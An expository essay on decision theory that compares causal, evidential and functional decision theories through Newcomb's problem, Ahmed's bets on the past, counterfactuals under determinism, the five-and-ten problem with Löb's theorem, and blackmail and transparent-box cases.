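Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer whether or not the scenario counts as Newcomb's problem. If it does, CDT recommends one-boxing, which most people find attractive when the Predictor is nearly perfect. If it doesn't, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor can't arise, so intuitions about it are no evidence against CDT. When the Predictor uses categories and is only moderately accurate, CDT recommends two-boxing, which Neal thinks is correct.

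The argument does weaken one common reason for preferring EDT, which is that one-boxing is so appealing when the Predictor almost never fails. But EDT also recommends one-boxing when the Predictor uses a simulation, so, as Neal acknowledges, that case can't show directly which theory is right. The two theories disagree when the Predictor uses categories. If someone would still take one box when that Predictor is 77% accurate, the fact that a more accurate one might have to simulate her gives her no reason to change her mind.

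## What does "if I chose otherwise" mean when the choice is already settled?

Emmy has just taken both boxes and found $1,000. A two-boxer tells her that she would have got nothing if she had taken only the opaque box. But suppose the past and the laws of nature together guaranteed that she would take both. Then any world in which she takes only the opaque box has a different past or different laws, and whether the two-boxer is right may depend on which one we imagine changing.

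A program's code can settle its choice too. If a program uses no random numbers, its code and input determine its output, and a program that can read its own code may be able to predict that output. To compare its options, it then has to calculate what would happen if it took an action its code rules out.

### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, invented a case with no Predictor, in which the past plays the Predictor's part. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's 2014 book of the same name, describes it. Alice must choose between two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her now to take Bet 2. She is highly confident that her choice is free and also that earlier causes determine it. Her winnings are:

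| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

If determinism is true, two of these four results can't happen. If Alice takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2.

CDT recommends Bet 1. Alice can't influence the past, so CDT uses the same probability for P whichever bet she is considering. Call it p. Then:

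U(Bet 1) = p × 10 − (1 − p) × 1 = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that this refutes CDT, because CDT ranks a bet Alice is certain to lose above one she is certain to win.

Like Gary Drescher's example of the raised hand, the case links a fact about the distant past to what someone does now. The payoffs of Ahmed's bets depend on that fact, yet under CDT, Alice should act as though her choice were no evidence about it.

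Some causal decision theorists accept the advice to take Bet 1. As Weirich explains, they grant that taking Bet 1 is a sign that P is false, but reply that if P is false, Alice would have lost even more with Bet 2. They also defend two-boxing with a Predictor that never errs, because one-boxing still gives up a sure $1,000. Their reply depends on the claim that Alice *would have* lost $10 with Bet 2. If determinism is true, she could lose $10 only if a law of nature failed, so we need to know what makes such a claim true.

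### Small miracles

What we say about an imagined case depends on which facts we keep fixed. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow describes two people on a tall building with no safety net below. One says, "If you jumped, you would die." The other replies that he has no wish to die, so if he jumped, there would be a net. The first speaker keeps fixed the fact that there is no net, while the second keeps fixed his own wish to live. The second speaker's claim *backtracks*, because it changes something earlier to make sense of the jump. CDT needs claims like the first speaker's, about what an act would lead to.

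On the standard account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in those most like ours. Determinism makes these worlds hard to choose. If two worlds have the same deterministic laws and match exactly at one moment, they match at every moment. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that any difference in the present therefore requires either a broken law or a different distant past.

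In David Lewis's 1979 account, the closest possible worlds in which an agent chooses otherwise match ours until the act or shortly before it. A tiny event, which Lewis called a small miracle, then violates our laws of nature and leads to the different act. Afterwards everything obeys those laws again. The account works well for everyday claims such as "if I had dropped the cup, it would have broken", because it changes the act and almost nothing else.

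It works badly for Alice. Suppose she is going to take Bet 2, so that P is true. In the closest worlds where she takes Bet 1, the past is the same, and *our* laws still lead from that past to Bet 2. P is therefore still true, and she collects $10. But our laws fail in those worlds, and Alice is confident that they hold.

The alternative is to keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only microscopically. The philosopher Cian Dorr defends this view, and the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that it would lead CDT to Ahmed's verdict. On this view, if Alice had taken Bet 1, the past would have been different and P would have been false. Ahmed similarly sees Alice as choosing between worlds whose pasts were different all along.

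But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that the same problem arises with a slightly different bet. The new bet is on the proposition that the laws of nature lead from the exact state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday to Alice taking Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would have been the same whichever bet Alice took, so whether this proposition is true would not have depended on her choice. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 again, which is certain to lose.

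### Betting on the laws

Small miracles cause a second difficulty, which Ahmed also identified. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) describes a scientist who is writing a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. She is almost certain that it does. She has only the conclusion left to write, in which she can endorse L or deny it. She cares only about being right, so clearly she should endorse it.

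With Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT allows her to deny it, however strong her evidence. There are four possibilities:

| How things actually are | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will endorse it | Right | Right, because L would have been false |
| L is true and she will deny it | Wrong, because L would have been false | Wrong |
| L is false and she will endorse it | Wrong | Right or wrong |
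| L is false and she will deny it | Right or wrong | Right |

Denying L is never worse than endorsing it. In the first row, L and the past guarantee that she will endorse L, so in the closest worlds where she denies it, the past is the same but L is false, and her denial is correct. This argument doesn't depend on how confident she is in L.

Gallow's version is even simpler. You are certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and never violated. Bet A pays $10 if there are no violations and nothing if there are. Bet B pays $1 if there are no violations and $11 if there are. You should obviously take A. But if you are going to take A, on Lewis's account a miracle would have occurred if you had taken B, so you would have won $11 instead of $10. If you are going to take B, a miracle would have occurred if you had taken A, so you would have won nothing instead of $1. CDT therefore rates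 B as $1 better either way.

### Why one repair is not enough

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga, 2021) proves that no theory in a large family can handle every such case, whatever account of counterfactuals it adopts. These theories all value an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. They differ only in how they interpret "on the supposition that". The family includes EDT and the versions of CDT proposed by Lewis, Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper.

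Elga's proof uses two cases in which a person has the same beliefs but wants different things. In both, she thinks D, the claim that certain deterministic laws hold, is more likely true than not. In the first case, she can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right, so she should raise her hand.

In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, implies that she will raise her hand now. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence H, so by the usual argument for two-boxing, she should keep her hand down and collect the bonus.

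On the supposition that she raises her hand, let a be the probability she should assign to D and H both being true, and b the probability she should assign to H being true and D false. On the supposition that she keeps her hand down, let d be the probability she should assign to H being true and D false, and f the probability she should assign to both being false. If her hand stays down, D and H can't both be true. If her hand goes up and D is true, H must be true as well.

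To favour raising her hand in the first case, a theory needs

a > d + f

To favour keeping it down in the second case, however small the bonus, it needs

a + b ≤ d

Together these imply that a is greater than a + b + f, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities and can't be negative. So a causal decision theorist has to give up betting on well-supported laws, two-boxing when the "forecast" is a fact about the distant past, or this way of valuing acts.

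### Is Alice really deciding?

James Joyce responded to Ahmed in 2016 by questioning whether causal dominance arguments apply to such cases. According to Kment, Joyce considers an Alice who is confident but not certain that determinism is true. If it is true, only one of the bets is compatible with the past and the laws, so she has no real choice. She should therefore consider only what would happen if determinism were false, in which case Bet 1 is better. Elga notes that Joyce's full view is subtler, and that its main point is that this is not a genuine Newcomb problem.

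Kment replies, as any compatibilist would, that the past could determine Alice's act *by* determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also thinks Joyce's reasoning would lead to terrible bets. Suppose one bet pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, while another loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly certain of determinism should take the first bet. If she ignores the case in which determinism is true, she will take the second and risk $1,000,000 to win $1.

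### Ignoring what would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, take the possibility of determinism into account and ignore particular outcomes instead. They describe Simone, who is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H would win her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and lose her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she will refuse the bet. Under CDT, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or $9,899.90. Yet if she accepts, H must be false, and she will lose $10.

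Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win the car if H were true and she took the bet. They argue that this is irrelevant to her decision, because she knows that winning would violate a law, and hoping for that is wishful thinking. Their *selective* version of CDT excludes such outcomes before the calculation. For Ahmed's Alice, this leaves only a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2.

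If the Predictor in Newcomb's problem sometimes makes mistakes, Emmy can't rule out any of the four combinations of forecast and choice. She may believe that some combination would break the laws of nature, but she doesn't know which, so she considers all four and takes both boxes. This gives causal decision theorists an attractive way to treat Alice and Emmy differently.

Kment finds a case that the selective theory gets wrong. Yesterday, out of Alice's sight, someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of landing heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. The coin makes it lawfully possible to win or lose either bet, so on Kment's reading of the theory there is nothing to cross out. If p is again the probability of P, the calculated probability of winning is 0.4 + 0.6p for Bet 1 and 0.6p for Bet 2, so the theory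 recommends Bet 1. But if Alice takes Bet 1, P is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, so she has a 40% chance of winning. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she has a 60% chance of winning.

### A mixture of EDT and CDT

Kment's own theory says that a deliberator must accept every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She should then judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all those facts. If Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false and Alice loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1. The theory also gives the right answer in the coin case.

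It follows that someone who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice should use EDT's calculation, and someone who is certain that they don't should use CDT's. Anyone who is unsure should use a weighted average of the two. In Newcomb's problem, then, someone certain of determinism should take one box even if the Predictor is fallible, while someone certain that her choice is undetermined should take both.

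A small change in Emmy's beliefs about determinism can reverse which choice Kment values more. Suppose the Predictor is 99% accurate and Emmy thinks the million is 50% likely to be there. If she is sure that the past makes one choice 99.99% likely but doesn't guarantee it, Kment values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes sure that the past guarantees her choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising. If both choices are compatible with the past, Emmy learns nothing from finding out that one-boxing is. Under determinism, only one choice is compatible with the past, so she learns that she will one-box and that the million is probably there.

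That explains the jump, but two-boxers may dislike the implications. Suppose Emmy thinks determinism is only 1% likely and considers herself equally likely to make either choice. With the same figures, Kment's formula favours one-boxing by about $3,900. It favours two-boxing only if she thinks determinism is less than about 0.2% likely. So under a theory that began as a repair of CDT, almost everyone who takes determinism seriously should one-box. The right choice would depend on a question about physics that has no bearing on how the Predictor works.

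### Keeping both the past and the laws

Intuitively, if Alice had chosen differently, the laws would still have held *and* the distant past would have been the same. Two of the replies are attempts to preserve both judgments.

Williamson and Sandgren allow the closest worlds to be impossible ones. On their view, if I had dropped the cup, the Big Bang would have been no different and physics would still have been true, even if the two together imply that I held on to it. That world contains only a small impossibility. Following the philosopher Daniel Nolan, they compare a world in which every statement is true with one just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle. The second is much more like our world, so they count a world as closer if it contains fewer impossibilities.

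This solves the scientist's problem, because L would be true whether she endorsed or denied it. It does not help Alice, because P would also be true whichever bet she took, and she would still seem to have a chance of winning $10. Kment points out that Williamson and Sandgren need to combine impossible worlds with their selective theory to get both cases right, and considers it a weakness that they use two separate repairs for such similar problems.

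Gallow keeps both judgments without impossible worlds. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models in which an intervention on a choice changes only its effects. A model with variables for Alice's choice and for whether anything violates the laws has no arrow between them, so if she had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws. Similarly, in a model with variables for her choice and for the initial state of the universe, that state would have been the same if she had chosen differently. But Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, so no model can contain all three variables, and it doesn't follow that the laws and the initial state would both have been the same.

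So Gallow gives up a rule that most theories accept, namely that if A would have been true and B would have been true, then "A and B" would have been true. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* shows how strange this is for someone placing bets. If you are confident that nothing violates the laws and that you know the initial state of the universe, Gallow's theory implies that you should accept a deal that pays $1 if the laws hold and costs $1 if they don't, and also a similar deal about the initial state. But the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept a single deal that pays $2 if you are right about both, $1 if you are right about one and nothing otherwise.

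Each repair has a drawback, but Ahmed's case identifies a real fault in the usual formulation of CDT. This formulation considers Alice's act apart from the past that produces it, so it gives weight to $10 that she knows she can never collect. In this case, critics are right that CDT leaves the agent out of the causal system. Their criticism does not apply directly to Newcomb's problem with a fallible Predictor, where a few people do receive $1,001,000.

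### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a much simpler choice, with no Predictor and no bet on the past. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about getting more money. It should obviously take the $10. But if it knows itself well enough to be sure that it will, it may have no sensible way to work out what would happen if it took the $5.

EDT runs into trouble at once. The value of taking the $5 depends on the probability of each outcome given that act, which the standard formula defines as a ratio. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, the ratio is

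P(outcome and takes $5) ÷ P(takes $5) = 0 ÷ 0

which has no value. Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid, because it requires a rational agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1. What a deterministic program will do follows logically from its code and its input, so an agent that knows both should be certain of its own act.

A rule against assigning probability 0 or 1 to one's own options may suit people, but a program that can calculate its own output would still have no way to become uncertain about it. Rabinowicz suggests starting from conditional probabilities, which avoids dividing by zero, but the agent could still believe something absurd about an act it is certain not to perform.

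CDT sets the act by an intervention in a causal graph, so it doesn't divide by the act's probability. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that someone has to draw the graph. An accurate description of a machine would describe its transistors, none of which is "the act". Treating the act as a single variable could also leave out important effects, such as the machine overheating because some choices take too much computation.

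### A proof that makes itself true

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse than get stuck. Demski and Garrabrant give short programs for such an agent and for its world, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world program pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 and $5 if it takes the $5. The agent's program is:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
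2. If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X is provable". Löb's theorem says that

□(□X → X) → □X

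By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove the quoted claim for any statement X. But a system that could do that could prove every statement, including false ones.

The argument also uses "if" as it is used in formal logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, then the moon is made of cheese" is true because Paris is not in Spain.

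Now let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent will find a proof of it.
2. S says that the $5 is better, so the agent will take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. It will not take the $10, so "if I take $10, I get $0" is also true, simply because its first part is false.
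5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. The agent can prove step 5 itself, because it knows its own code and the world's.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and S is true of this agent. But the agent treats S as information about what would happen if it took the $10, even though the second half of S is true only because it doesn't take the $10.

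They admit they slightly rigged the example by making the $10 the default. A fairer program would look for any proof about what both acts lead to, then take the better act. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this simple world, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes more complicated. If someone replaced the world program with one that does the same thing in a more roundabout way, the agent would find a spurious proof first.

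People seem to be immune to this problem. Someone certain to take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief is absurd, but it does no harm because it still makes the $5 look worse. The agent, however, acts on an equally absurd belief about the $10.

### Would a little uncertainty help?

If an agent accepts that its hardware might fail, it can't be certain what it will do. Every act then has a probability above zero, so EDT no longer has to divide by zero, but spurious proofs are often still possible. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can still work within that 95%.

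An agent that is uncertain about its choice can still have unreasonable beliefs about its other options. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane and many bad things would follow. If it goes left *because* going right would mean that it was insane, its reasoning has gone wrong.

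An example with invented numbers shows how EDT makes this mistake. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent will later do harm worth 100. If the agent goes right only when damaged, EDT gives going right an expected value of −90, so going left looks much better. Soares and Fallenstein give an earlier version of the example, in which an agent takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit it. They attribute the mistake to a spurious correlation, because the agent is learning about what would make it go right, not what going right would lead to.

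CDT avoids this error because intervening to set the act doesn't change the probability of damage. The cosmic ray, like the gene in Nozick's story about the man who took up baseball, influences both the act and the harm. So this example counts against EDT, unlike Alice's bets, which are a problem for CDT.

### Learning by exploring

A program could also try out its options. *Epsilon-exploration* makes an agent choose at random with some small probability, epsilon. If the agent plays similar games often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and learn that it gets $10.

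This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploring as a separate situation and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. It might also be able to prove what it was about to do, which would make the spurious proofs possible again. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever an agent is too sure it will take a particular action, it should take a different one.

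Exploration works well in the five-and-ten problem, where an act has the same result whether the agent chose it at random or for a reason. It can mislead when someone is predicting the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and wants to hire somebody who would not steal even if nobody would find out. The interviewer may not foresee a rare random theft, or may dismiss it as a freak event, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent tries it, even though an agent that stole as a policy would never get the job.

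The same thing would happen with the Predictor. Suppose an agent normally one-boxes but occasionally takes both boxes at random, and the Predictor can foresee only its normal choice. When the agent randomly takes both boxes, it will find $1,001,000. It will learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, which is CDT's answer, because choosing acts at random is how one would measure the values CDT assigns to them. If the agent then starts taking both boxes routinely, the Predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty.

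### What Alice and the program have in common

Alice and the proof-searching agent each have only one act compatible with everything already settled, so to evaluate another act they must imagine that something else is different too. For Alice, this could be a law of nature or the past. For the program, it could be the hardware, and a cosmic ray that flips the output is very like one of Lewis's small miracles. But Lewis uses the miracle only to set up the imagined case, whereas an agent that expects to choose the other act only after a real cosmic ray strike will infer that it would be damaged if it chose that act.

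If the hardware works perfectly, the program has to reason as if its code produced an output that it doesn't produce. This is logically impossible, like a false sum, though it breaks no law of physics. Demski and Garrabrant call a claim about such a case a *counterlogical*, and note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle one. Williamson and Sandgren's account, which uses impossible worlds, comes nearest to doing so, but it doesn't specify exactly which impossible worlds are closer to the actual world than others. A program would need that ranking. Without it, the program could derive any conclusion about taking the $10, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

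Any agent that uses the ratio formula and is certain what it will do must divide by zero when it evaluates any other act, even if it isn't a computer and doesn't rely on proofs. Alice avoids this problem, even if she is certain of determinism, as long as she doesn't yet know which bet the past has led her to take. Her difficulty comes from a link between her act and the past, and EDT has no trouble with it.

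Löb's theorem causes trouble only for agents that search for proofs about their own code and read the logician's "if" as a guide to action. Their mistake is also harder to correct than Alice's. If Alice follows CDT and takes Bet 1 repeatedly, she loses a dollar each time and can see that the $10 never arrives. The program expects $5 and gets $5, so its experience always confirms the statement that misled it.

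Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answer looks easy because we view the problem from outside. Anyone who describes the five-and-ten problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can imagine putting a different agent in the gap. Alexei is in the same position with the video game. The program can't observe the gap because the program itself fills it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that even if we say agents simply invent their counterfactuals and none are correct, we still have to explain why people reliably take the $10, since they must be doing something right.

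## Should an agent choose as if it also settled the forecast?

If the Predictor works by modelling how Emmy makes decisions, her way of deciding operates both in her head and in the model. Some researchers conclude that she should choose for both, by asking what would happen if her way of deciding led to one-boxing wherever anyone runs or models it, rather than what would happen if she herself took one box. On this view, she should leave the $1,000 behind, because the model would have reached the same answer and the Predictor would have put in the million.

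### From timeless to functional decision theory

This proposal came from outside academic philosophy. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted *updateless decision theory* on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality. Under this theory, an agent should do whatever would have seemed wisest before it observed anything. In 2010 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *timeless decision theory*. An agent following it chooses as if it were determining the result of an abstract computation that its brain, its copies and accurate forecasters all carry out.

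*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed these ideas into FDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defended it. Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky's argument for a new theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares retell it, compares two offers to someone who follows CDT. The first would bind her, before the Predictor examines her, to take only one box. She should accept, because this would cause the million to be there. The second would bind her not to smoke, in an imaginary case where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. She should refuse, because she would give up a pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer.

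The Predictor in Newcomb's Problem models the agent's reasoning and the smoking lesion doesn't, a difference that matters to choice. Neither CDT nor EDT in its simplest form accounts for it. CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking, while EDT recommends one-boxing and not smoking. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would recommend one-boxing *and* smoking, and FDT does so because of this difference.

### Playing against your twin

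Suppose Emmy and a perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each may cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own money:

| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Emmy cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Emmy gets $0, her twin $1,001,000 |
| Emmy defects | Emmy gets $1,001,000, her twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Emmy's possible winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with her twin's choice in place of the forecast. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

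Under CDT, Emmy assigns the same probability, q, to her twin cooperating whether she is considering cooperating or defecting. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

Under EDT, Emmy asks what her choice would tell her about her twin's. Cooperating means that her twin cooperates too, so it is worth $1,000,000, while defecting is worth $1,000. FDT gives the same figures for a different reason. Emmy thinks that she and her twin are both following this same reasoning, so they will either both cooperate or both defect.

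EDT and FDT give different advice in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. Emmy has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

- she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter;
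- she has termites and will not pay when she gets the letter.

Emmy receives the letter, which explains all this. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure she has them. EDT therefore tells her to pay. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because the reasoning holds even if she knows her own psychology perfectly.

But paying has no effect on the termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, people who would pay lose an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $100,900. People who would refuse lose an average of $100,000. Under FDT, Emmy's decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, so she should refuse. CDT also implies that she should refuse.

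### Physical and logical causation

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who has seen one result can predict the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is only a coincidence. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator, the other would still be pink.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on that function. Others call this relation logical causation. The agreement between calculators on Earth has a common cause, since their designers learned the same arithmetic. But if aliens on the far side of the universe had worked out arithmetic for themselves, their calculators would give the same answers as ours without any shared history to explain the match.

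FDT adds a variable to the causal graph for the output of the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to her act and to any accurate forecast of that act. She then intervenes on this output, whereas in CDT she intervenes on the act.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the Predictor has examined Emmy, so earlier physical causes connect her choice to the forecast. An agent who intervenes on her decision rule in a mechanised graph will therefore one-box without appealing to logical causation, which is needed only when the matching procedures have separate origins, as with the aliens' calculators.

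Two-boxers answer that taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more, whatever the forecast was. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes Emmy's act but not the output of her decision procedure. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT requires anything so strange. When Emmy imagines taking one box, she can imagine that her decision procedure told her to. She only has to keep the contents of the box the same, which is possible because the Predictor sometimes makes mistakes. This is a good answer if the Predictor is fallible, but if it is perfect, CDT requires her to imagine it making a mistake this time.

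An agent that treats the forecast as independent of its choice can lose money. In *Death in Damascus*, a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, using an appointment book that always lists the right city. Suppose the man values his life at $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo would cost him $1,000. Death will be wherever he goes, so under EDT and FDT he should stay and save the money. Under CDT, he should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee.

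Joyce's account of deliberation lets the man settle where both cities look equally good, which happens when he is 50.05% likely to stay. Each city then seems to be worth $499,500, as if he had about an even chance of surviving. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death can't foresee. Letting the coin decide where he goes would actually give him an even chance. But CDT also values this at $499,500 before the price, so by CDT he should refuse the coin, and he then dies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't agree that their theory goes wrong in cases like this. If it does, the case supports EDT as much as FDT.

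### When the agent can see the money

Suppose again that the Predictor is right 99% of the time, but the boxes are transparent. If Emmy sees the million, she should also take the other $1,000 according to EDT and CDT, but leave it according to FDT.

Under FDT, she considers what her procedure outputs for the input "I can see the million". That output also affects how likely she is to see the million at all. If it is one-boxing, she finds the million 99% of the time, and otherwise takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

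0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

If it is two-boxing, she finds the million only when the Predictor makes a mistake:

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

These are the average winnings under each rule, and nobody disputes them. FDT is unusual in requiring Emmy to use them while she is looking at the money. Under FDT, she uses what she sees only to identify which of her procedure's outputs she is now choosing.

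This seems less odd in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Emmy is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she is going to pay $1,000 when they get there. Once she arrives, paying gains her nothing, so under CDT and EDT she won't pay. The driver will probably foresee this and leave her behind. Under FDT she pays, so she usually gets the ride.

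Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people think Emmy should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. They conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Another explanation is that Emmy owes the driver something because she made him a promise and he then saved her life, while she owes the Predictor nothing. The desert story would be a better test of FDT without the promise and the gratitude, for example if a machine demanded that she burn the money. In that version, giving up the money is much less obviously right.

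### Keeping a card secret

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why a whole policy can matter more than a single act. Emmy draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who only has to be good at working out how she thinks. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Emmy loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

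Bob does best by being honest. If he thinks there is a probability b that the card is high, his expected loss is

(1 − b) × p² + b × (1 − p)²

which is lowest when p = b. Emmy wants him to think that her card is low.

Suppose she draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, so this looks like the obvious thing to do. But Bob can work out that she would reason this way. Whenever she hides a card, he will conclude that it is high, and she will lose a dollar. If she never shows her card, hiding it tells him nothing, so he always says 1/2:

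| Emmy's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the deal, Emmy would want to commit to never showing her card. Under updateless decision theory, she hides a low card even without that commitment, although showing it would save her 25 cents. She plays only once, so she isn't protecting a reputation. A causal decision theorist can agree that the commitment would be worth making and still say that someone who hasn't made it should show a low card.

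Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses whole policies, although they think this matters only when several agents are involved.

Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if an agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. An embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self won't have known enough to make all its later decisions. It is also unclear how much of her present knowledge Emmy should set aside. The plan that looked best when she was ten may have rested on beliefs she now knows to be false.

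### What is rationality for?

The sharpest disagreement about FDT concerns blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Once the program is running, only the payment can stop it. She runs it only if she forecasts that the victim will pay.

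Under CDT and EDT, a victim who has received the demand pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under FDT, the victim refuses, because people who would refuse rarely receive a demand. If the blackmailer wrongly targets a fraction e of such people, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing whenever e is below 0.001. At 0.0009, the average loss from refusing is $900, but the few victims who do receive a demand lose $1,000,000 each when they could have paid $1,000.

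Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, finds this advice insane. In his version, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 and is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. He thinks she should obviously pay, because she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

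A defender of FDT replied online that the victim can't assume she is real, because she might be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. That seems right unless the blackmailer forecasts by running a conscious simulation. In that case, a victim who cares about her real counterpart may have a reason to refuse under CDT too.

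Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They know of no *fair* problem in which FDT wins less on average than a rival theory. A problem is fair if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it.

Schwarz replies that the comparison depends on how you measure success. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's demand, or who can already see the million, those who follow CDT do far better. Followers of FDT do better over a lifetime because they get into good situations more often. He also doubts that fairness has a neutral definition. A two-boxer could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the chooser can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition.

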